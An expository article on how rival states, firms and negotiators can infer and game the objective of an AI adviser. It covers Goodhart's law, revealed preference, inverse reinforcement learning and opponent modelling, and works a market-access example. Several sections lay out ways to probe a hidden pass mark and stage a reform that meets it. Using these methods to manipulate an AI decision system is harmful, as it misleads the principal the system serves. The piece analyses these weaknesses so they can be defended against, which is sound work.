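# How rival states, firms and negotiating partners game an AI adviser whose objective they know

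## The adviser, its measure and the party on the other side

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends or takes decisions according to how they score on some measure, such as a trade balance, a count of concessions won, or the number of months since the last border incident. It works for a principal, which may be a state, a firm or a person. The counterparty is the party on the other side, which has its own interests and can react to what the adviser does. A counterparty that works out the measure can supply whatever raises the score and withhold what the principal wanted. This is called gaming, and it is much older than AI. Exporters, banks and schools have all gamed human officials whose targets they knew. An AI adviser may be more consistent than an official, applying one measure in the same way to thousands of parties, any of whom can study it.

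### Advisers now in use

Procurement has gone furthest in letting software negotiate. The company Pactum sells software that negotiates with its clients' suppliers. *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, by Pactum's chief executive, Korjus, describes two settings that keep the software within bounds. A "Contract Space" lists the terms open to negotiation, and a "Value Function" sets how much each term and each trade-off between terms is worth to the client. Rule-based software then calculates offers, samples large numbers of possible contracts to find good counter-offers, and can commit the client to a deal on its own. Language models help word the messages.

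The value function is an estimate. According to Fortune's *Skype mafia backs AI startup automating contract negotiations* (2019), Pactum's program read a client's existing contracts to predict the client's preferences, such as how much revenue it would give up for faster payment. On a more recent sales page, *Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation*, Pactum says its product for supplier-level terms improves payment terms, rebates and discounts. All of these show up in the accounts straight away, unlike a supplier's decision to lower quality to pay for the discount.

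Retailers are only beginning to use such tools, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), which cites Pactum's own website in counting Walmart as a Pactum customer. The amount of human control varies. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research centre MIT CTL, reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently bought goods without human approval. Suppliers are automating too. Yicai Global's *AI Is Transforming How China’s Foreign Trade Sector Does Business* reports from the Canton Fair that Chinese trading firms now use AI in preliminary negotiations.

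Diplomats mostly use AI to prepare for talks. The Russian state news agency TASS reports in *AI assists in preparing for talks* that Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, recommended asking a model how a draft agreement could better reflect Russia's stance. A columnist reports in Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* that other governments use AI to model negotiating scenarios, but thinks no serious diplomat would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

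The closest thing to a scored adviser in this field is an experimental simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. *Strategic Headwinds*, a CSIS publication, explains that the user assembles a draft Ukraine–Russia agreement from 20 provisions on territory, security, economics and justice. The simulator then shows Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe each with a satisfaction score, a negotiability score, and a minimum satisfaction below which that party would probably abandon the talks. The provision scores run from 0 to 10 and come from a survey of experts. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS said in a radio story carried by WBGO (2025) that his lab also trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. In November 2025, CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* used this work to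 comment on a proposal then under discussion.

CSIS gives the aim of the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* as preventing future conflict, but the simulator shows whether each party's estimated satisfaction clears its threshold. A government that intends to break an agreement may be quite satisfied with it on the day of signing. The simulator is on the open web, so any delegation can try out drafts and watch the scores change. This need not matter much while people make the decisions, and CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* describes its mediation tools as aids that do not replace human judgement. Judging by public accounts, an AI system that settles tariffs or alliances by itself is still hypothetical.

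### Why the adviser works from a proxy

Payment terms and satisfaction scores are proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the adviser optimises in place of the true objective, which is what the principal wants.

A game-playing program hardly needs a proxy for success. A hand of poker ends within minutes, the rules settle who won, and the program can play millions more hands to test a strategy. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers have essentially solved two-player limit Texas Hold'em. Even in this closed setting, the opponent accounts for much of the difficulty. Two players face about 2.8 trillion possible situations without betting. A simplified version of the betting raises that to the order of 10¹⁸, and any bet may be a bluff.

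A trade agreement takes years to produce benefits, and economists dispute how much of the later change in exports it caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The value of an alliance becomes clear in a war, which may never happen, perhaps because the alliance deterred it. A buyer finds out how reliable a supplier is when there is a shortage. The adviser has to make a recommendation long before these outcomes are known, so it needs a quantity that it can observe at the time.

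Manheim gives the more general reason that anyone who steers a system with a model simpler than the system will steer it imperfectly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the reward function, the formula that a learning system maximises. They argue that it is impractical to write one that fully captures a complex real-world task, so it is often better to treat the formula as a proxy from the start.

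Mistakes also take longer to correct when outcomes are slow. While a poker program's errors show up as lost chips the same evening, a government that misjudges a partner's good faith may not find out for five years, and even then its officials may disagree about what happened.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when someone optimises a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such a collapse. In its set-up, a regulator has a goal G but cannot act on it directly, so it admits every case in which a metric M reaches a threshold c. An adviser that recommends a contract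 or treaty once its score is high enough is a regulator in this sense.

Manheim's blog post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* illustrates most of the mechanisms with basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height goes with basketball ability, but loosely, so a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably a worse player than a star who stands 6 feet 3.
- Extremal Goodhart appears at the far end of the scale, where the usual relationship may no longer hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
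- Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator acts on something that merely goes along with the goal. A person who notices that good players are tall will not grow by practising.
- Adversarial Goodhart takes a second person. Suppose a scout signs players by height, the players hear of it, and the shorter ones put lifts in their shoes.

Manheim's real-world example of the adversarial kind is Enron, the American energy company. Some electricity markets set output and prices with an optimisation program whose criteria the participants know. An owner of power plants or lines can move those prices by timing maintenance strategically, and Enron did so legally.

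Noise, extremes and mistaken causes can separate a proxy from its objective without anyone profiting. In the adversarial case, someone who gains from the gap opens it on purpose, which changes how often one should expect trouble. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often accidental failures occur in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. They drew a true reward at random, built a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and trained on each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That is common, but the drop did not occur in about four out of five experiments. These were toy worlds in which the proxies went wrong in random directions, whereas a counterparty looks for the cases where the proxy fails.

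Limiting optimisation also helps less when another party is gaming the adviser. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimisation early enough to avoid the drop. Manheim accepts that limits on optimisation can prevent accidents but considers them ineffective against an exploitative opponent. If the adviser accepts any result above a threshold, for example, an opponent who knows the threshold needs to fake only enough to reach it.

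Manheim and Garrabrant reduce the adversarial case to two lines. With P for the principal and C for the counterparty:

M_P = G_P + X

M_C = G_C × X

Here X is whatever changes the principal's score, M_P, without affecting the principal's goal. The counterparty sees M_P first, then favours situations in which X is high and its own goal, G_C, is well served. The adviser picks those situations because it chooses by M_P. If X averages zero, the counterparty's metric, M_C, is uncorrelated with G_C over the full range of situations and correlates with it only among those the principal selects. Manheim calls the counterparty's choice of metric parasitic because pursuing M_C would be useless if nobody were selecting on M_P.

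### The market-access example

For example, country A might have an AI adviser that decides whether a partner, country B, has earned access to A's market. A wants B to permanently stop subsidising its exporters. Confirming that B had done so would take years, so the adviser scores what it can observe during a review: decrees issued, payments stopped, and months without a complaint.

If B gets access, B gains 10 and A loses 6, with all values in the same units. If B changes genuinely, B loses 7 and A gains 9. If B only stages the change for the length of the review, B loses 2 and A gains nothing. Both options earn the same passing score, and A follows its adviser's recommendation.

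| B's choice | Adviser's decision | B's net gain | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine change | Grant access | 10 − 7 = 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Staged change | Grant access | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| No change | Refuse access | 0 | 0 |

In the notation above, if the passing score is 9, genuine change is G_P = 9 and X = 0, and staged change is G_P = 0 and X = 9. Both add up to 9, so the adviser reports a success in either case.

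Staging brings B 5 more than honesty would but leaves A 9 worse off, so their combined payoff falls by 4. Staging can also hurt B, because once A expects it, A does better to refuse access, and B loses the 3 it would have gained from an honest deal. If A cannot tell whether B's change is genuine or staged, access is worth granting only when A puts the chance of genuine change above two in three, since 9 times that chance has to exceed 6. A sincere B would therefore give up some of its gain for a way to prove its sincerity.

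B had no interest in A's score until A attached a prize to it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the possibly invented story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. They class it as adversarial, along with cases like Enron's. In practice, it differs from those cases in that the principal supplies the motive, and so can also change the size of the prize or when it is awarded.

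### Other ways for a second party to interfere

Manheim lists five kinds of failure that arise when several parties optimise in the same system, and some require no ill will. In accidental steering, the parties' combined actions push the system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. In a coordination failure, parties with compatible goals work against each other, as when research groups write competing grant applications with effort they would all rather spend on research.

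The remaining kinds involve an opponent, and B could use any of them. Adversarial optimisation means seeking situations where the victim's model performs badly. If B really suspends its subsidies for a year and then resumes them, all of the adviser's observations were true, but B has exploited a rule that ended monitoring too soon.

Input spoofing means manufacturing evidence, as traders do when they post orders they intend to cancel and sellers do when they post false reviews. B would be spoofing if it published invented budget figures. Filtering, which Manheim groups with spoofing, hides some true information without adding anything false. Financial firms do this when they use private venues for trades they do not want others to see. B might pressure the companies most likely to complain, so that more months pass without a complaint. These distinctions matter for defence because an audit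 may catch invented figures but will find nothing wrong with a genuine suspension that B plans to reverse.

In goal co-option, the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and rewrites the victim's reward function, data or output. B might, for example, break into A's computers and edit the scoring rule. The blog post defines the category more broadly, to include exploiting quirks in the victim's goal, which the published paper classes as adversarial optimisation. The paper's narrower definition seems more useful, because computer security is the remedy for tampering but does very little against gaming. B can stage a change without access to A's systems if it has a fair idea of what the adviser counts.

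## How a counterparty works out what the adviser optimises

Part of an adviser's objective is often public, and a counterparty can find it in an afternoon's reading. A tender that lists its award criteria and their weights reveals most of the objective, and a minister's speech about bringing down the trade deficit reveals its main term. Sellers of negotiation software advertise what it improves, as Pactum does on its sales page, where suppliers can read it too.

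A counterparty can also use public material to rehearse. In *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, a 2024 article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Gerald McMahon suggests that officials could practise for a negotiation against avatars of their counterparts, built from speeches, writings, videos and even emails and phone calls. He was speculating, and thought the technology might be far off. An AI adviser should be easier to imitate than a minister, because if it runs on a commercial model, the counterparty can probably buy access to the same one.

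A private copy would lack the principal's instructions and confidential data, but it might still bargain much like the original. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 language models haggle over prices with six kinds of simulated trader. They sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening with a tough offer and holding to it, or accepting early. No model changed style with a different kind of trader, and behaviour differed much more between models than within any one model. A counterparty could therefore learn quite a lot from a few hundred practice rounds against a private copy. It is hard to say how much, because all the models in the main experiment had the same instructions, and the counterparty doesn't have the principal's instructions.

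### Past decisions and revealed preference

Where the rules are secret, the counterparty can study what the adviser has already approved and refused. Economists use a method called revealed preference to infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she presumably values the first at least as much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the method to an adversary's radar. A drone changes its speed or position, the radar adapts, and the drone's operator uses a series of these changes and responses to estimate what the radar is maximising.

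The operator first has to check whether the radar is maximising anything. The test comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, who proved in 1967 that a set of choices fits some utility function (a formula that gives every option a value) exactly when the choices contain no contradictory cycle. If an agent picked X when it could have afforded Y, and Y when it could have afforded Z, it must not pick Z when X would have cost less. The same rule applies to longer chains. A computer can check this quickly, even for a long record. Officials who answer to a succession of ministers may well fail the test, but an adviser that applies one formula should pass it, so the adviser is easier to study.

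In the market-access example, suppose A's adviser has already reviewed three other countries. The adviser's score is a weighted sum of decrees issued and subsidy payments stopped, with fixed weights. Each country could deliver a certain number of decrees, a certain number of stopped payments, or a proportional mix of the two, and the adviser chose which to demand.

| Review | What the country could deliver | What the adviser demanded | What B can infer about one stopped payment |
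|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 decrees or 4 stopped payments | 4 stopped payments | Scores at least as much as 1 decree |
| 2 | 6 decrees or 2 stopped payments | 6 decrees | Scores at most as much as 3 decrees |
| 3 | 4 decrees or 2 stopped payments | 2 stopped payments | Scores at least as much as 2 decrees |

B knows from three decisions that a stopped payment counts as much as between two and three decrees. If the two weights add up to 1, the weight on payments is between 0.67 and 0.75.

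These choices also pass Afriat's test. They would fail if, in a fourth review, the adviser demanded two stopped payments from a country that could have delivered eight decrees instead. In review 2, the adviser took six decrees when two stopped payments were available. In the fourth, it would be taking two stopped payments when the country could have delivered six decrees with effort to spare. No fixed weights fit both decisions, because a stopped payment would have to be worth at most three decrees and at least four.

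The range in this example is narrow because B knows that the score is a weighted sum of two things. Without that assumption, Afriat's theorem gives a family of utility functions that fit the record equally well. Krishnamurthy explains that choices reveal only an ordering, so any transformation that keeps the options in the same order, such as squaring positive values, leads to the same decisions. He therefore considers a single best-fitting utility function useless and estimates the set of possible ones, which can still be used to predict future choices within limits.

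If any utility function of this kind fits a finite record of choices, then so does one that is continuous and has diminishing returns. So B could miss a sudden jump in the adviser's score, such as a bonus for twelve quiet months in a row, no matter how carefully B studied the record.

### Sequences of decisions

Many decisions come in sequences. Each month, A's adviser might keep monitoring a partner, grant access or end the review, and its choice affects its options the next month. Inverse reinforcement learning applies revealed preference to such sequences, working back from behaviour to a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a given reward function to the behaviour that earns the most reward over time.

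In the classical version, the outsider knows what the agent does in every state of affairs, and how each possible action changes the odds of moving from one state to another. Each state carries an unknown cost, which is just a negative reward. If the agent is behaving optimally, it cannot lower its long-run cost by taking some other action once and then returning to its usual policy. Krishnamurthy writes this condition as:

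(P(μ*) − P(u)) (I − ρP(μ*))⁻¹ c ≤ 0, for every action u

Here c is the list of costs, P(u) gives the probabilities of moving between states under action u, μ* is the agent's observed policy, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. The expression (I − ρP(μ*))⁻¹ c gives the total discounted cost of following the observed policy from each state.

Many cost lists satisfy these inequalities. If every cost is zero, any behaviour is optimal, so the list fits whatever the agent does. Doubling all the costs, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change whether the inequalities hold.

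Doubling the costs would not matter to B, because it changes no prediction. B's difficulty is with reward functions that all fit what the adviser has done so far but predict different actions next. Suppose the adviser has granted access to four partners, each after twelve quiet months. It may score one point for each quiet month and require twelve. It may be estimating the probability that a reform is genuine, and happen to reach the required confidence after about a year. Or it may earn credit for closing cases within a year. All three explanations predict access for a partner that repeats what the first four did, so B could copy them.

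B still wants to know which is right. If the adviser is rewarded for closing cases, B is wasting effort by staying quiet. If the adviser is estimating sincerity, twelve quiet months may not help once B publishes a budget that still includes the subsidies.

### Offers in the course of a negotiation

Every offer in a negotiation provides new evidence about the adviser's objective. The study of how to use such evidence is called opponent modelling. The field was already large enough to survey in 2016, when *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues) reviewed it and sorted its models into types.

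The simplest models of an opponent's preferences count how often it asks for each term. The negotiating agent in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) assumes that an opponent prefers the terms it asks for most often, and estimates the weight of each issue by comparing successive blocks of offers. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competition agent that updates a similar frequency model with each bid it receives. If A's adviser demands monthly inspections in all of its first ten offers but starts lowering its tariff demand at the fifth, inspections probably matter more to it than the tariff. This inference assumes that a negotiator gives up last what it values most, so it fails against one that holds on to a demand it doesn't value so that it can trade it away later.

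Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, start with a list of candidate preference profiles and adjust the probability of each after every offer. Unlike counting, this method uses how much an offer is worth as a whole. A negotiation typically lasts only 5 to 30 moves, which provides little data, so they restrict what a profile can look like. The value of an offer is a weighted sum over the issues. The weights depend only on how the issues rank, so with two issues the more important one gets 2/3 and the other 1/3. On each issue, the opponent wants as much as possible, as little as possible, or some amount in between.

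They also assume that the opponent concedes steadily, so that its offer in round t should be worth about 1 − 0.05t to itself. A profile becomes less likely the further its valuation of the offer, u, lies from this predicted value, u′:

P(offer | profile) ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

The spread σ expresses how closely the opponent keeps to the schedule.

Suppose B assigns a 50% probability to each of two profiles for A's adviser, one that ranks stopped payments first and one that ranks decrees first. In round 2, the adviser keeps its full demand on payments and settles for 70% of its demand on decrees. The predicted value of the offer is 0.9.

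- If payments come first, the offer is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.9. This matches the prediction, so the likelihood is 1.
- If decrees come first, the offer is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8. With σ at 0.1, the likelihood is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

B's new probability that payments come first is 1 / (1 + 0.61), or 62%, so B has learned rather little from one offer. If the adviser still insists on payments in round 4 and accepts 40% on decrees, the same calculation raises B's estimate to 92%.

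These figures depend on B's guess about how the adviser concedes. With σ at 0.05, B would already have been 88% sure after the first of the two offers, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that being too certain of that guess can lead to wrong results. The number of profiles also grows quickly, from 120 possible rankings for five issues to about 3.6 million for ten. For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore estimate each issue separately, which is faster but less accurate.

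A counterparty can also use what the adviser says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn remarks into statements such as "prefers issue 1", and treats the probability of hearing such a statement as equal to that issue's share of the weights. In the example above, if the adviser had called payments its priority while making the round 2 offer, B's 62% would have become 77%.

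Konishi and colleagues tested this in a simulated dispute over a sports facility with six parties and five issues, where only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The average squared error in the estimated preferences was 189 when the agent used offers alone, 163 when a language model guessed the preferences directly, and 159 with the combined method. The typical error fell modestly, from about 13.7 points with offers alone to 12.6 with the combined method, and for one of the five opponents, the mayor, offers alone gave the best estimate. Konishi and colleagues assume that what people say is broadly truthful and leave bluffing to future work.

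Test offers take the most effort, because B has to make an actual offer. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, describes agents that estimate how likely the other side is to accept a given proposal. An agent with this estimate can pick the deal it likes best among those the other side would accept, so negotiators tend to keep their acceptance rule secret.

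A fixed pass mark is especially easy to find. Suppose B knows how many points each item scores and that the pass mark is a whole number from 1 to 16. B can halve the remaining range with each package it proposes. If the adviser rejects a package worth 8, then accepts packages worth 12, 10 and 9, B knows after four answers that the pass mark is 9. If B had chosen packages at random, it might have needed many more answers.

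In a real negotiation, the first acceptance may bind B to a package that is too generous, so B would prefer to test with unofficial drafts or exchange information with countries that have been through a review. Suppliers can do this more easily than states. When one program negotiates with thousands of suppliers, each negotiation serves as a test offer, and the others can learn from it if they talk to each other.

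### How well language models infer a hidden type

The methods so far are formulas that someone has to set up for each case. A counterparty might prefer to give a language model the transcript and ask what the other side wants. Zhang and colleagues built the TERMS-Bench test partly to measure how well language models can do this.

In TERMS-Bench, a language model buys or sells one item and haggles over the price for up to ten rounds. The other trader has a hidden type, which consists of its reservation value (the worst price it would take), its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Formulas with some randomness use this type to determine the trader's prices, acceptances and walk-outs, and a separate language model only puts these moves into words. The researchers therefore know the correct answer in every round, which they would not if two language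 models were bargaining. Each of the 13 models went through the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of three scenarios and six kinds of trader.

The models reported their estimates of the type as they bargained. Zhang and colleagues averaged three errors, each running from 0 for a perfect estimate to 1:

- the error in the reservation value, as a share of the permitted price range
- the error in urgency
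- a Brier score for stance, which punishes confident wrong guesses most. Giving each of the three stances an equal chance would score 0.33.

| Model | Average error about the hidden type |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 |

The other six models scored between 0.228 and 0.247. General ability seems to matter surprisingly little, since GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues included as a weaker reference model, did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every frontier model's error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, even as evidence came in, and stance was the largest part of that error. Grok 4.20 had the best estimates but ranked only in the middle for gains from bargaining, so inferring a type and profiting from it look like separate skills.

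This is some evidence against the idea that anyone with a chatbot can infer an adviser's objective from a conversation, but it probably understates what a determined counterparty could do. The models in TERMS-Bench had no published rules for the traders they faced, no private copy of them and no record of their past decisions. They also had to do the inference themselves, whereas B could use a language model to read the messages and a Bayesian formula to update its estimates. Finally, the models were estimating a trader's price limit, impatience and temperament rather than the weights in a score, so their errors do not carry over directly to an adviser like A's.

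### How much precision gaming requires

B can rarely recover the exact weights. Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that several profiles may predict almost the same values for a sequence of bids, so B cannot tell from the bids which profile is right. If an item never came up in an earlier review, B cannot tell whether the adviser would count it. B also sees only decisions, not scores. If officials sometimes overrule the adviser, the record reflects two objectives, and if A has changed the weights, the older part of the record is misleading. An adviser may even act to hide its objective, which Krishnamurthy discusses for radars.

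B often doesn't need the exact weights. Hindriks and Tykhonov, citing earlier work on trade-offs, say that knowing how the other side ranks the issues is typically enough to propose good trade-offs. They mean honest deals, where each side gives way on what it values less, but a party that wants a high score while conceding little needs much the same information.

Suppose issuing a decree lowers B's payoff by 0.2 and stopping a payment lowers it by 2, in the units of the market-access example. B then does better to score through decrees unless a stopped payment counts for more than ten of them. B estimates from the three past reviews that it counts for two to three, so the estimate could be off by a factor of three without changing B's choice. A ranking alone would not be quite enough, because B needs to know roughly how much more a stopped payment counts than a decree.

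Precision matters more when B wants to only just reach the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 9, a decree scores 1, and B has already decided to stop two payments. Stopping them scores between 4 and 6 points together, so B needs between three and five decrees. If B issues five to be safe because it doesn't know the exact weight, at most two are unnecessary. B then loses at most 0.4, while access to A's market is worth 10.

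## How a counterparty responds to a known scoring rule

Once B has a fair idea of the weights and the pass mark, it has to decide how much to change, and whether any of the change should be real. Computer scientists call the study of this decision strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of school admissions. Pupils whose parents own more books do better at school, so a program trained on past records would probably take the number of books into account. But books are cheap, so parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

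With the adviser and B as the players, their model runs as follows:

1. The adviser publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case by its observable features.
2. B, whose original features are x, may show different features y instead, at a cost c(x, y).
3. The adviser sees only y and applies its rule.
4. The adviser succeeds if its decision about y is the right decision about x.

B picks the y that gives it the most after subtracting the cost. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Earlier models of problems such as spam filtering often assumed that whatever one side won, the other lost. Hardt and colleagues think this assumption fits badly, because a college and a good student both gain when the student gets in. An honest deal in the market-access example also benefits both sides, leaving A and B each better off by 3.

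### Who games a pass mark

A country that already passes has no reason to change anything. A country that fails will change its features in the least burdensome way that lets it pass, provided acceptance is worth more to it than the burden of changing. The gaming therefore comes from countries just below the pass mark, where distance from the mark is measured by how burdensome the change would be.

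In the earlier example, the pass mark is 9, and each decree adds 1 point and costs 0.2. If access were worth only 1, countries starting with 5 to 8 points would issue enough decrees to pass, because they would need at most four, costing 0.8. A country with 4 points would need five, which would cost 1, as much as access is worth. But access is worth 10, so every country below the pass mark gains by issuing enough decrees to pass. Even a country starting from 0 would spend only 1.8.

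An adviser that expects this could raise the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the correct cut-off is 50, but a published cut-off of 52 sorts everyone correctly once people have responded to it. With access worth 1, moving the pass mark from 9 to 13 would do the same, since only countries already on 9 or more would gain by issuing the decrees needed to reach it. With access worth 10, the pass mark would have to be 58. A country that deserved access with 9 points would then issue 49 pointless decrees, at a cost of 9.8, to gain access worth 10. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) discusses this burden on the deserving, and notes that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to improve their credit scores.

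### When every extra point pays

Some rewards are graded. A might cut its tariff a little further for each point B scores, in which case B has a reason to game wherever it starts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this case. In a simple version of their model, B chooses a to maximise:

b·a − (a − n)² / (2g)

- a is the level B shows.
- n is B's natural level, which it would show if nothing depended on the score.
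- b is the slope of the rule, meaning the extra reward for each extra point.
- g is B's gaming ability. The higher it is, the less B pays to move away from n.

Because the cost rises with the square of the distance, the first point of exaggeration is cheap and each further one costs more. B keeps adding points until the last one costs as much as it earns, which happens when (a − n)/g = b. Therefore:

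a = n + bg

With n = 3, g = 4 and b = 1, B shows 7. The four extra points bring B a reward of 4 and a loss of 16/8 = 2.

Gaming on its own need not mislead the adviser. If every country had a gaming ability of 4, every score would be 4 points too high, and the adviser could subtract 4 and recover the natural levels exactly. Differences in gaming ability are what destroy information, because the adviser can't tell whether a high score comes from a high n or a high g. Here is a comparison between B and another applicant, country C:

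| Country | Natural level n | Gaming ability g | Level shown when b = 1 | Level shown when b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

At the steeper slope, B looks better than C even though B's natural level is far lower. Halving the slope corrects the order.

If natural level and gaming ability are unrelated across countries, the share of the variation in n that the adviser can recover from a, using a straight-line estimate, is:

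σₙ² / (σₙ² + b²σ_g²)

where σₙ and σ_g measure how widely n and g vary. When the two vary equally, the share is 80% at a slope of 0.5, 50% at a slope of 1 and 20% at a slope of 2. At a slope of zero it is 100%, so the measure is most informative when the adviser ignores it. This is the reason for relying less on a measure that others can manipulate, which is one way to reweight a score.

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find the same pattern in a model of signalling. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural level. They also find that showing someone's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If banks began to set B's interest rates by the ratings of A's adviser, B would have a second reason to inflate its score, and A would learn less from the score even though A had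 not changed how it was measured.

Gaming ability can also represent how badly a party wants the reward, since wanting the reward more has the same effect on what the party shows as finding it easier to game. A country desperate for A's market would therefore look more reformed than an equally unreformed country with other buyers.

All this assumes that the adviser cares about n and not g. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found a case where gaming ability was worth knowing about, though it studied human test-takers and is only an analogue here. Many Brazilian school-leavers took a national exam, the ENEM, that was used to measure the quality of their schools. From 2009, federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times, so similar students sat the same exam with different stakes. Where the stakes rose, the score gap between private and public school students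 widened by roughly 10%, as one would expect if richer families buy more preparation. Yet the correlation between scores and later persistence and graduation at college also rose, by roughly 10 to 30% depending on the outcome. Preparation seems to have improved a broad range of skills that students needed later.

I would not expect this to carry over to B.

Issuing nine decrees quickly may require a capable civil service, but it is weak evidence that the subsidies will stay stopped. Frankel and Kartik mention online sellers as a case where gaming and quality could even be negatively related, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product.

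### Gaming and real improvement

The models so far treat every change B makes as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object that evaluators want some of the effort people make to raise their scores. For example, a student may respond to an exam by learning the material.

In the market-access example, B gains 3 from genuine change and 8 from staged change, so it stages the change. The value of access doesn't affect the difference between the two. If access were worth 20, B would gain 13 from genuine change and 18 from staging. Reducing the value of access can make matters worse for A, because at any value between 2 and 7, B still gains from staging but would lose from genuine change.

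Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a scoring rule can induce real effort. The evaluator sees only features, and each feature depends on how much effort the other party puts into various actions. Some weighted sum of the features will induce the desired effort unless the party could replace a unit of that effort with less than a unit of other effort and leave every feature at least as high. In that case, no rule that rewards higher features will induce it.

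B can replace 7 units of reform with 2 units of staging, or about 0.29 units of staging per unit of reform, so reform fails the test by a wide margin. As long as staging matches reform on everything the adviser observes, A cannot obtain reform by changing the weights on decrees, payments and quiet months. A more elaborate formula would not help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule of this kind works, a weighted sum does too.

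A scoring rule can encourage honest effort even when each feature is easier to raise by gaming, because gaming has to match honest effort on all the features together. In the paper's classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A unit of studying adds 2 to the student's effective effort on both. A unit of cheating adds 3 on the test alone, and a unit of copying adds 3 on the homework alone. Studying is the less efficient way to raise either mark, but matching one unit of it on both takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or one and a third units in total.

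Whether the student studies still depends on how the two pieces of work are weighted. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the two count equally, a unit of effort earns 2 marks if spent studying and 1.5 if spent on either shortcut. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, a unit of effort spent cheating on it earns 2.4, so the student cheats.

B's position would change in the same way if staging cost more. Suppose faking the decrees cost 1, faking the stopped payments 3 and arranging the quiet months 4. Reform costs 7, so each fake would cost less than reform, but all three together would cost 8. B would therefore reform if the adviser insisted on all three.

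Repeated evaluation can also favour real effort. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises work by Harris and colleagues on repeated evaluations in which improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming does not. The evaluator can then induce a wider range of desirable behaviour. If B had to stage its change afresh at each review, four reviews would cost it 8, again more than the 7 for reforming once. This helps only if A keeps reviewing and B expects it to.

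Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator already knows how each kind of effort affects the features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat getting that knowledge as the main difficulty. They call an action improvement if it changes the outcome the evaluator cares about, and gaming if it changes only the features. To reward improvement, the evaluator has to know what causes the outcome, which it cannot learn from a correlation in past records. For example, books in the home predict success at school, but that correlation doesn't show whether buying more books would help.

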